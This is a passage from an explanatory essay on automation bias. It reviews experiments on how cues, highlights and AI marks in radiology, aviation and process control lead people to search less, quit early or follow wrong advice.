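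The reliability of the cues matters too. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were either 100% or 75% reliable. Cues improved performance overall, but participants found expected targets faster and more accurately than less expected ones. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) reports that people detected unexpected targets near a cued object more often when the cues were partly reliable than when they were fully reliable.

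That makes sense if people using a perfect cue need to examine only the object it marks. When one cue in four is wrong, they have to look around, and may then see things the cue didn't mark.

### Weaker effects in later experiments

Later experiments found less tunnelling. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments, one on a wide desktop display, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in a moving virtual-reality scene. In each, participants searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a rarer, more important target that never had a cue. Cues made the search for routine targets more efficient in all three experiments. For the important target, Warden found a trend towards tunnelling, but the evidence is too weak to establish an effect.

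*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022) found no overall loss. Forty soldiers guarded a virtual-reality checkpoint and judged from an approaching figure's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each soldier completed one block of trials without highlights, one with a yellow box around the approaching figure and one with a soft yellow glow.

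Soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, and neither kind of highlight made a significant overall difference. The researchers made some of the civilians appear only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. With the soft glow, soldiers reported 81% of these civilians and 90% of the others. With the yellow box or no highlight, the gap was not statistically significant. The gap with the glow may reflect tunnelling, but it is one result among many comparisons, and the glow also seems to have flickered and irritated some participants.

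The experiment was a weak test of tunnelling because the highlights didn't make soldiers look at the approaching figure any sooner. That was probably because he could appear in only four places. Highlights that attract no extra attention can't draw much away from the windows. The system also highlighted some passing civilians by mistake, which gave soldiers a reason to ignore the highlights.

The civilians in the windows were also predictable. They appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of four windows, and moved continuously. Soldiers often noticed them in peripheral vision, and reported 72% of those they never looked at directly. The nuclear device appeared in only 10% of trials. The SEEV model predicts that flags will impair detection most for rare events in unpredictable places, because operators have little other reason to look there. Many of the events that a monitoring system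 fails to flag are rare and occur in unpredictable places.

A strong cue can also lead people to neglect evidence that they can see. In the 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues had 56 people search for an object among 48 in a room. Some had an arrow in their headset pointing to the object, some had a small map marking it, and some had only a picture of it. For one group, the cue identified the wrong object in 17% of trials.

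The arrow and the map helped more than the picture when they were right. But the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed when it was wrong, without carefully examining the object. People who had only a picture still had to search the room and compare objects.

### The cost of being searched last

A highlight can draw attention away from unflagged items just by leading people to look at the highlighted items first, even if it doesn't hold their attention for too long.

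In a simple model of search, a person inspects one item after another and stops on finding the target. On average they get through half of the other items first. Warden and colleagues write the search time as

$$ST=a+\frac{nT}{2}$$

where *n* is the number of other items, *T* the time to reject each one, and *a* the time to confirm the target and respond. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, a perfect cue cut the search time from about 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimate from this that people took 0.29 seconds to reject an object and 4.6 seconds to confirm the target and respond.

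Suppose that a display has 20 items, one of which is the target. Without highlights, the person finds it after an average of 10.5 inspections. Now highlight four items, and suppose that the person always checks these first:

- If the target is highlighted, they find it after an average of 2.5 inspections.
- If it is not, they inspect all four highlighted items in vain and then need an average of 8.5 more, which makes 12.5.

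A highlight in the right place saves eight inspections, while highlights in the wrong places cost two. If *p* is the probability that the target is among the highlighted items, the average number of inspections is

$$2.5\,p+12.5\,(1-p)=12.5-10\,p$$

This is less than 10.5 when *p* is greater than 20%. That is also the share of items with a highlight, and the match is no accident. With *M* items, of which *H* have highlights, the average is

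$$\frac{M+H+1}{2}-\frac{pM}{2}$$

compared with (*M* + 1)/2 without highlights. Highlighting therefore saves time whenever *p* is greater than *H*/*M*, or in other words, whenever it does better than marking items at random. Each additional highlight adds half an inspection to the search for an unhighlighted target.

Fisher and Tan report that people can take longer to find a target with highlighting than without it, at least when the display offers few options. This finding, known as the highlighting paradox, conflicts with the model, under which almost any sensible highlighting should help.

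One possible explanation is that people don't always start with the highlighted items. Suppose the target is highlighted half the time. People who check the four highlighted items first need 7.5 inspections on average, while people who check them last need 13.5. If people start with the highlighted items in only 40% of searches, they need 11.1 inspections on average, more than they would need without highlights. Highlighting helps only if they start there in more than half of searches.

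A highlight can also save less time on a small display. If one of five items is highlighted and has a 50% chance of being the target, the highlight saves an average of only 0.75 inspections. At 0.29 seconds each, that is about a fifth of a second, so a short hesitation over what the highlight means would cancel the benefit. The potential gain is larger when a search is slow. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues tested realistic Space Shuttle displays in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance* and found that correct highlighting helped people search the poorly laid-out ones.

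Designers can also choose which items to highlight. Fisher, Coury and colleagues (1989), in *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays*, looked for the choice that gives the shortest average search of a long list. In the simple model, designers should highlight every item that is more likely than average to be the target. With 20 items, this means every item with a probability above 5%. Because this rule depends only on probability, a fault with a 1% probability is left unhighlighted and searched later, even if it is the one that could destroy the plant.

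### When time runs out

Two extra inspections are a small nuisance when searching in an office, but in a control room the event may be over before the operator finds it. The gauge warnings in Skitka's cockpit study, for example, lasted ten seconds.

A person who has time to inspect only eight of the 20 items has a 40% chance of finding any given target when nothing is highlighted. When four items are highlighted, they inspect those first and have four inspections left for the other 16. They are certain to find a highlighted target, but their chance of finding an unhighlighted one falls to 25%.

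| Inspections possible | Chance of finding the target without highlights | Chance of finding an unhighlighted target when four others are highlighted | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 8 | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| 12 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 16 | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

This imaginary operator's loss is *N*, and it is largest when there is just enough time to check the highlighted items. The highlights may still be worthwhile. If the system highlights 90% of targets, an operator with time for eight inspections finds 92.5% of all targets, compared with 40% without highlights. An unhighlighted target would have to be 36 times as harmful as a highlighted one to outweigh that gain.

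The model assumes that people never check an item twice or overlook a target they inspect. Wu and Feit's participants were less methodical. They missed a quarter of the plain events, although they moved between icons about three times a second during those events. That rate would allow 46 moves in 15 seconds, more than enough to visit all 32 icons once. Real operators may therefore miss unflagged events even when they have enough time to check everything.

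According to the model, the loss disappears if operators have time to inspect and use every item. But the medical students in the prescribing experiment had no time limit and still missed more errors when the software had flagged something else. Looking at flagged items first can't explain those misses unless the students also stopped before checking the rest.

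## Why a flag can end a search too early

Early quitting means ending a search before examining all the relevant material. It may explain some of the errors that the medical students missed in the prescribing experiment. A flag can cause early quitting even when a person checks the flagged item and correctly decides it is harmless.

### When people stop looking

A radiologist who finds a tumour knows that the search has succeeded, but a healthy image contains no sign that there is nothing to find. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) point out in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people also have no clear memory of where they have looked and can rarely check every item. They therefore have to decide when to stop looking.

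In a simple model of that decision, people stop when the chance that a target remains falls below some level, called the quitting threshold. Suppose that a share *b* of images contain a target, and that a person has examined a fraction *c* of the image without finding one. If they never overlook a target they look at, the chance that one remains is

$$P=\frac{b\,(1-c)}{1-b\,c}$$

If a third of images contain a target, the chance that a given image contains one is 33% at the start and 20% after half of it has been searched without finding one. Someone who gives up when the chance falls to 10% stops after searching 78% of the image. If only one image in five contains a target, the same person stops after searching 56%. People therefore search less when targets are rarer, and miss a larger share of them.

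Cancer is much rarer than this in breast screening. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that Dutch radiologists found it in 0.72% of the women screened in 2024, or about one in 139. Radiologists search the images despite these odds, so their quitting threshold must be far below 10%. Even so, doctors diagnose about another 2,200 cancers a year in women who had a negative result within the previous two years. In studies of such cancers, experts who reviewed the earlier images judged that radiologists had missed 14% to 35% of them. Gommers cites the vision researchers Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans, who say that people often miss things they rarely find.

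A flag changes the person's initial estimate of the chance that a target is present. If the software marks most targets and the item it marked turns out to be harmless, there is probably no target elsewhere, because the software would usually have marked that target instead. The person then needs to search less of the remaining image before reaching their threshold for stopping.

### A red circle around the wrong letter

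Moher and colleagues tested this on 163 people, nearly all recruited online. Each display had 12 grey letters, rotated at random and half hidden in noise that imitated the texture of breast tissue. Participants had to decide whether there was a T among the Ls. A third of the 300 displays contained a T.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, who all saw the same images. One group saw no marks, and the other two sometimes saw a red circle around a letter. When an image contained the target, a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. The rest of the time, the circle was around an L. Half of the images without a T also had a circle around an L. The researchers told the two groups that saw circles only that the circle would sometimes mark the target.

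| | No circles | Unreliable circles (25%) | Reliable circles (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| All Ts found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Time to report no T, circle on an L | 4.45 s | 4.51 s | 3.28 s |
| Time to report no T, no circle | 4.38 s | 4.43 s | 3.53 s |

The first column gives results for the corresponding displays without circles.

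People with reliable circles found more Ts overall, but when the circle was on the wrong letter, they found only 42% of the Ts elsewhere, compared with 63% for people without circles. *N*, the extra misses caused by the flags, was therefore 21 percentage points. The researchers chose at random which Ts to leave unmarked, so the unmarked ones were no harder to see.

The reliable circles marked 75 of every 100 Ts. They helped people find about 20 more of those 75 but made them miss about five more of the 25 unmarked Ts. The circles would do net harm only if missing an unmarked T were more than 3.7 times as bad as missing a marked one.

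When there was no T and the circle was on an L, people with reliable circles gave up 26% sooner than people without circles. Most of that difference came from a general habit of stopping sooner, since they also gave up 19% sooner on displays without a circle. A circle on an L shortened the search by another quarter of a second. We would expect early quitting to produce both shorter searches and more misses. If people had only wanted stronger evidence before reporting a T, they would have had no reason to stop looking sooner.

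### More than distraction

In this experiment, people stopped searching early only when the red circle usually marked a T. A red circle on a grey display can draw attention to the wrong place, but that alone did not end the search. People with unreliable circles saw the same red circle, more often on the wrong letter, and still found as many of the other Ts as people without circles. They weren't ignoring the circle, because when it was on the T, they found that T almost a second sooner than people without circles did.

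Distraction may still contribute. In an earlier experiment by Moher, a conspicuous object that was never the target also made people stop searching sooner and miss more targets. That object was a solid red bar, which may have stood out more than a thin circle.

Early quitting was partly reasonable. Once people with reliable circles had rejected the circled letter, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20%. It was 43% with unreliable circles and 33% on displays without circles. Participants had some idea of this, and on average guessed 23% with reliable circles and 37% with unreliable ones. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all displays with a circle, including the ones where the circle was on the T.)

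The model with a 10% threshold predicts that, with a chance of 20%, people would search 56% of the other letters, compared with 78% for people without circles. That fits the behaviour of the group with reliable circles. But the model also predicts that people with unreliable circles would search 85%, whereas they actually searched no longer than people without circles.

The extra quarter of a second is harder to justify. In both groups with circles, a display without a circle never contained a T, so people should have stopped sooner on those displays, but the group with reliable circles took longer. They evidently hadn't worked out the pattern, since they guessed that 18% of these displays contained a T. But they guessed 23% for displays where the circle was on an L, so by their own estimates they gave up sooner where a T was more likely. The time saved may partly reflect a quicker start,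 because a circle gives people an obvious place to begin.

A shorter search time is also an imperfect sign of neglect. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eyes during a similar task, using red circles to imitate the prompts of computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Moher and colleagues report that people in this study looked at less of the display when there were marks, and missed more targets when the mark was on something else. But Drew and colleagues did not find that people finished sooner. People can therefore neglect part of an image without finishing early, for example by spending the time on the marked places. Some images had several marks, which makes the times harder to interpret.

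The pattern may also change when targets are very rare. In an experiment by Russell and Kunar, most of the data came from a condition in which only 2% of displays contained a target. People took longer to finish when a circle was on a non-target than when there was no circle. They may have treated the absence of a circle as a stronger reason to stop than a circle on a non-target.

### Does this happen to radiologists?

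People who search for letters in online experiments have little training and little at stake. Moher and colleagues reply that radiologists search with the same visual system as everyone else, but years of practice could still teach them to finish a search properly.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight experienced readers at two British screening centres reread mammograms from 1996 with computer-aided detection (CAD). They examined each case unaided before seeing the prompts. They recalled 82% of the women with cancer when a prompt was on the tumour but only 15% when none was, which at first glance suggests that the prompts had a large effect.

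Neglect probably didn't cause most of that gap. The sample included cancers that doctors diagnosed years later and may have been barely visible in 1996. The software marked 94% of the cancers found at the original screening but only 17% of the later ones, so it tended to mark tumours that were easier to see. Also, no group read the same images without CAD.

Gilbert and colleagues' figures also do not show that misplaced prompts reduce recalls. Readers recalled 25% of the women with cancer whose only prompts were in the wrong place, compared with 7% of those with no prompt. But the misplaced prompts may have caused some of those recalls. Among healthy women, readers also recalled more of those with a prompt (7%) than of those without (2%).

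Readers also recalled more women when the prompts were large. The software drew larger prompts where it calculated a higher probability of cancer. When a prompt correctly marked a mass, readers recalled 94% of the women if it was large and 71% if it was small. Large prompts may have marked more obvious tumours, but readers also recalled healthy women more often when the prompts were large. For masses, they recalled 10% of healthy women with large prompts and 5% with small ones. For specks of calcium, the rates were 45% and 3%, although only 11 healthy women had a large calcium prompt. Readers therefore seem to have responded to the software's confidence, or to something in the image that also raised its score. These rates reflect how readers judged marked places and don't measure how well they searched the others.

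In a fairer test, the same radiologists read the same images with and without marks. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues did this in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), with 12 Dutch screening radiologists who had 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. With the AI, they saw a risk category for each case and could click to show marks on suspicious regions.

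| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast area looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the tumour region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |

The radiologists became better overall at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They also recalled more cancers, but that increase alone narrowly missed statistical significance. They looked directly at about 14% less of the breast but spent the same total time, much as Drew and colleagues had found with their volunteers. Within a reading, they covered 7.5% of the breast before switching on the marks and 4.7% afterwards, though we would expect some drop because they had already seen the image.

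Gommers notes that experienced radiologists cover a smaller area than beginners and still perform better, so looking at less tissue isn't necessarily worse. The AI also seems to have prevented some search errors, in which the radiologist does not look at the tumour. Gommers attributes about 21 of the 165 misses without AI (12.7%) to search errors, and about 10 of the 115 misses with AI (8.7%), although the change in the percentage was not statistically significant.

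But this experiment doesn't show what happens to cancers that the AI misses, because the AI didn't clearly miss any. It rated all 75 cancer cases as at least intermediate risk. In the four it rated lowest, the radiologists' combined detections fell from 22 out of 48 without AI to 19 with it. One tumour accounted for that drop, as eight radiologists recalled the woman without AI and only four did with it.

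The radiologists finished sooner when the AI rated a case as low risk, taking 20.1 seconds instead of 25.1. None of these women had cancer, so the radiologists had no cancers to miss.

### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The study deliberately included 14 cases with a cancer that the AI had failed to detect. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This 32-point drop is larger than the 21-point drop in the letter experiment, so neither expertise nor familiarity with the task prevented it.

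However, early quitting may not be the main reason. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers fixed their eyes on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%. They also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. The readers became less willing to recall women whether or not there was a mark, which looks more like a higher threshold for recall than a reduced search. All the readers worked without AI first, so something else about the second round could also have made them stricter.

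AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that reading took 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more. It also reports that each look was slightly shorter with AI on the cancers the AI had missed. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract instead reports the shorter looks for healthy cases with false prompts, so this is weak evidence that readers examined missed cancers less closely.

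The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, a much larger share than it would miss in normal screening, but the drop of 32 points may not be exaggerated. In the letter experiment, people neglected the rest of the display only when the marks were reliable. If radiologists respond the same way, a better AI will miss fewer cancers, but radiologists will be more likely to miss the ones it misses.

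### When the total hides the losses

Flags don't always make radiologists look at less of an image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with computer-aided detection (CAD) boxes shown from the start and at least two weeks later without them. When a box was in the right place, the radiologists found the lung nodule sooner but then read for 4.9 seconds longer and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an earlier British study of colon scans in which CAD also drew readers to polyps sooner but made them spend longer on the scans.

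These eye-tracking results from the chest X-rays come only from images with a correctly marked nodule. The researchers also left 24 of the 120 nodules unmarked, and we can work out from their accuracy figures how many of these each radiologist found.

| | Marked nodules found, of 96 | Unmarked nodules found, of 24 | Total found, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1, without boxes | 67 | 14 | 81 |
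| Radiologist 1, with boxes | 80 | 17 | 97 |
| Radiologist 2, without boxes | 79 | 16 | 95 |
| Radiologist 2, with boxes | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3, without boxes | 61 | 11 | 72 |
| Radiologist 3, with boxes | 82 | 13 | 95 |

With the boxes, the second radiologist found 16 more of the marked nodules but 14 fewer of the unmarked ones. The total was 97 instead of 95, so a hospital that counted only the total would not notice this pattern. The other two radiologists found 13 and 21 more of the marked nodules, and three and two more of the unmarked ones. Three people are too few to show how common the second radiologist's pattern is.

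The same problem affects clinical studies. Moher and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether CAD has improved results in practice, and that Kunar and colleagues blame its disappointing performance partly on people relying on wrong marks. A small average benefit could mean that the marks do very little, or that they help people detect some cancers but make them more likely to miss others, as Alberdi and colleagues found.

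We can roughly estimate the hidden loss by combining the two recent mammography experiments. Suppose AI marks raise detection of marked cancers by 6 percentage points, about the gain Gommers and colleagues measured, and lower detection of unmarked cancers by 32 points, as in Taib and colleagues' test. Radiologists then find more cancers overall only if the AI marks more than 84% of them. If it marks 90%, then for every hundred cancers, radiologists find 5.4 more of the marked ones and 3.2 fewer of the unmarked ones.

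The loss would be smaller if the AI mostly missed cancers that radiologists also find hard to see, because radiologists working alone would find fewer of those. Moher and colleagues suggest that flags may well be wrong more often on difficult images. But the readers in Taib and colleagues' test, when working alone, found 71% of the cancers the AI missed. A clinic with the 90% system and these detection rates would record a gain of about two cancers per hundred, and its records would not show that its radiologists were missing three that they used to find.

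## How a flag changes the weight given to contradicting evidence

A radiologist who misses an unmarked cancer may never have looked closely at it, but an operator who follows a wrong automated instruction (a commission error) may have the contradicting evidence in plain view. The students in Skitka's cockpit study followed nearly four of six wrong instructions, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

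Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three explanations for why operators follow an alarm that other evidence contradicts. Suppose an alarm reports a failed pump while three gauges show normal flow. In incomplete checking, the operator shuts down the pump without checking every gauge. In active discounting, the operator reads the gauges, knows they contradict the alarm and still believes the alarm. In looking without seeing, the operator looks at every gauge but does not take in the readings.

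### A wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions steady by itself, but its valves and sensors sometimes failed. When one did, an alarm came on and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

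Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault. For some of them it also listed the steps to take, and for others it carried out those steps once they agreed. The researchers warned these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the log shows which readings each student opened.

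A diagnostic aid identified 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without it, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The wrong diagnosis therefore raised the error rate by about 36 percentage points. It made no significant difference whether the aid only named the fault or also helped with the repair.

Seven of those 18 students had not opened all the readings they needed to disprove the diagnosis, but the other 11 had. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because the numbers didn't fit. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, but students who noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it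 could have spent the same amount of time.

A second experiment tested this with 88 engineering students, all of whom had the aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 42 | 88 |
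| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Had not opened every necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |
| Had opened them all but could not report what they showed | not tested | 4 |
| Had opened them all and could report the contradiction | not tested | 1 |

Three of the four students who could not report the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It would have been normal if the aid had been right, but it was actually much lower. The one student who knew all the contradicting facts could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall all the readings they had needed, so the questions were not too hard.

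Half of the students in the second experiment had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide such errors into two kinds. In weak automation bias, which they consider close to negligence, people don't consult the contradicting evidence. In strong automation bias, people know of the evidence but defer to the system. Neither description fits well for the four students who opened the evidence, as instructed, without becoming aware of what it showed.

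Active discounting was rare in the capsule, with one clear case among 88 students, but it may have contributed to deaths in the Iraq War in 2003. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how the American Patriot missile system mistakenly fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. Operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. The incorrect displays gave them a reason to doubt the system in general, which is weaker than evidence that a particular aircraft was friendly.

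### Pilots who remembered a fire

Professional pilots also follow false warnings. In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator in which a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other signs of a fire were missing. According to Aviation Today (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire.

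Shutting down the engine doesn't prove that the pilots neglected the other indicators. A careful pilot could notice that the indicators were normal and still shut down the engine as a precaution, because ignoring a real fire may mean losing the aircraft, and a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine can usually land with the other.

But when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A pilot who was only being cautious would have had no reason to remember them. The pilots seem to have believed they had confirmed the fire, perhaps because they filled in the usual signs of one.

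This also complicates the memory test in the capsule experiment. The students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow may have misread it, or they may have read it correctly but remembered it wrongly because they had accepted the aid's diagnosis. The timing in the first experiment suggests that they misread it, since a student who noticed a surprising number would probably have paused over it. But there were only four such students, so we can't be sure.

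Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on aircraft icing, which can affect the wings or the tail. Pilots whose aid gave wrong advice did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They did not have to open a display to get this evidence, so incomplete checking is a less likely explanation here. Wrong advice also did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the ice.

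### The same information side by side

To test for discounting, Skitka gave students the conflicting information directly, so they didn't have to look for it. In three studies, students read about an emergency in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, learned how often each was right, and then chose which to follow. A general preference for the computer would have meant that they were discounting the gauges.

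In the airplane scenario, the student has heard a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices, in which the computer and the gauges were right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was close by or far away. (Skitka gives the highest figure as 99% in some places.)

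In the car scenario, half the students read that the computer warned of lost oil pressure while the gauges looked normal, and the other half read that the gauges showed the problem but the computer gave no warning. The nuclear-power scenario used the same arrangement for an overheating reactor.

Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, so an average of zero means no preference.

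| | Airplane | Car | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 70 | 69 | 61 |
| Average score | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Choices that followed the computer | 50.5% | 49.5% | 52% |
| Effect of risk | None | Students preferred to stop the car only in a safe neighbourhood | Students preferred to shut down the reactor, especially if radioactivity could escape |

No scenario produced an overall preference for the computer. In the airplane scenario, the great majority of students followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that the students made commission errors in the cockpit because they acted without looking at the gauges, and that people who see the readings don't discount them.

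The averages hide differences between students, though. In the airplane scenario, the two most common scores were −0.33, from following the gauges in 12 of the 18 choices, and +0.33, from following the computer in 12. The students who leaned towards the computer may have discounted the gauges, even though the average was near zero.

In the car and nuclear-power scenarios, the students also preferred action to inaction. They shut down the reactor about as often when the computer recommended it (68% of choices) as when the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer reported no problem (69%). The airplane scenario could not reveal this preference because both sources indicated that an engine should be turned off.

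A preference for action can lead people to follow false alarms even if they have no special faith in computers, because an alarm is usually a reason to act, while normal gauge readings are a reason to leave things alone. The same preference should also help people respond to evidence of trouble that has not been flagged. FirstEnergy's operators dismissed such evidence when AEP called, but unlike the students, they did not know how reliable their alarms were.

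Skitka calls this preference a bias, but it can be reasonable. Suppose that the computer reports a problem and is right a share *c* of the time, while the gauges show none and are right a share *g* of the time. If their errors are independent and the chance of a problem was *b* beforehand, then

$$\text{odds of a problem}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-g}{g}$$

If *b* is 50%, the computer is right 80% of the time and the gauges are right 90% of the time, the odds of a problem are 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, so the gauges are probably right. Shutting down the reactor is still the better choice if missing a real problem would be more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. If only one such situation in a thousand involved a real problem, missing it would have to be about 2,250 times as bad. The scenario did not tell students how common overheating was.

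The formula also shows that following the flag cannot be justified when *g* is 100%. This was the case in Skitka's cockpit, so when the aid contradicted the gauges, the odds that the aid was right were zero.

Skitka based the airplane scenario on a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani. Jovchevski and colleagues report that when an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. Skitka's students only read about the emergency, which is much easier than handling one. Pilots in a simulator have to gather the contradicting evidence themselves during the emergency. This fits Skitka's explanation, but the students also had no time pressure and had not seen the computer give a series of correct answers.

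### Doctors with wrong AI advice

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

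| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. If inexperienced radiologists could rate 60% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, correct suggestions would add about 20 percentage points and wrong ones would subtract about 40. Even so, radiologists with years of practice misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

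Some deference to the AI was understandable, because the radiologists had just seen ten good suggestions in a row and a BI-RADS rating requires more judgement than reading a gauge. A radiologist who rates four in five mammograms correctly and believes the AI gets nearly all of them right has good reason to follow it when they disagree, and in that case the mistake is in the estimate of the AI's reliability.

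The radiologists could see the whole mammogram, but they may have examined it less carefully once they had a suggestion. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether they did so or discounted what they saw. RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the study, reports that the researchers planned to use eye tracking next.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) is more informative on this point because the same readers judged the same images with and without AI. Nine readers searched brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a small natural widening where one artery branches off another.

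Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI, but only 23.3% of the time with the false marks. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. A failure to look is an unlikely explanation, because the mark points to the harmless feature. The inexperienced readers seem to have judged the same feature as more suspicious because the AI had marked it. However, each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, and a rating just above "unremarkable" may have expressed only slight doubt.

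The clearest sign of discounting comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study in which residents, who are doctors in specialist training, saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk from a large language model. The residents had to assign each case a BI-RADS category and decide what to do about it, such as whether to order further tests.

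The wrong estimates made residents' decisions less accurate but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their categories. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right category, they changed their plan to fit the AI's wrong estimate. Only 4.3% of evaluations showed the reverse, a wrong category with a correct plan. The residents who changed their plan after choosing the right category had interpreted the image correctly but gave that evidence too little weight when deciding what to do. Incomplete checking and looking without seeing do not explain this well.

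This also means a hospital could miss the problem if it checks only how well its doctors classify images. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that AI systems that write fluent, assured text may convey more confidence than their answers deserve. The studies it reviews did not test this directly.

### What more evidence on the screen can fix

If operators follow false alarms because they haven't checked everything, designers can make checking easier. Students in the capsule experiment checked less when checking took more work. For the simplest faults, which required opening two readings, they completed 97.6% of the necessary checks. For the most complex faults, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened, they completed 91.1%. A display that puts the relevant readings next to the alarm would remove some of this work.

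However, of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the two experiments, 16 had already opened every reading they needed, so showing them the readings more prominently might not have helped. Telling people to check may not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions did not reduce commission errors.

The display could help people who look at contradicting evidence without noticing the contradiction. The capsule's screen could have shown the actual nitrogen flow beside the flow expected if the diagnosis were right. Students would then not have had to remember what normal flow implied or notice the mismatch unprompted.

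Showing operators more raw evidence does even less to prevent discounting, because they already know what the evidence shows. The residents who chose the right BI-RADS category needed a better idea of how far to trust the AI's risk estimate, rather than another view of the breast. Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each AI output, and Skitka's students did use reliability figures when they had them. But these figures help only if they are accurate. If an AI gives a wrong answer a 99% probability, showing that number gives operators another reason to discount what they can see.

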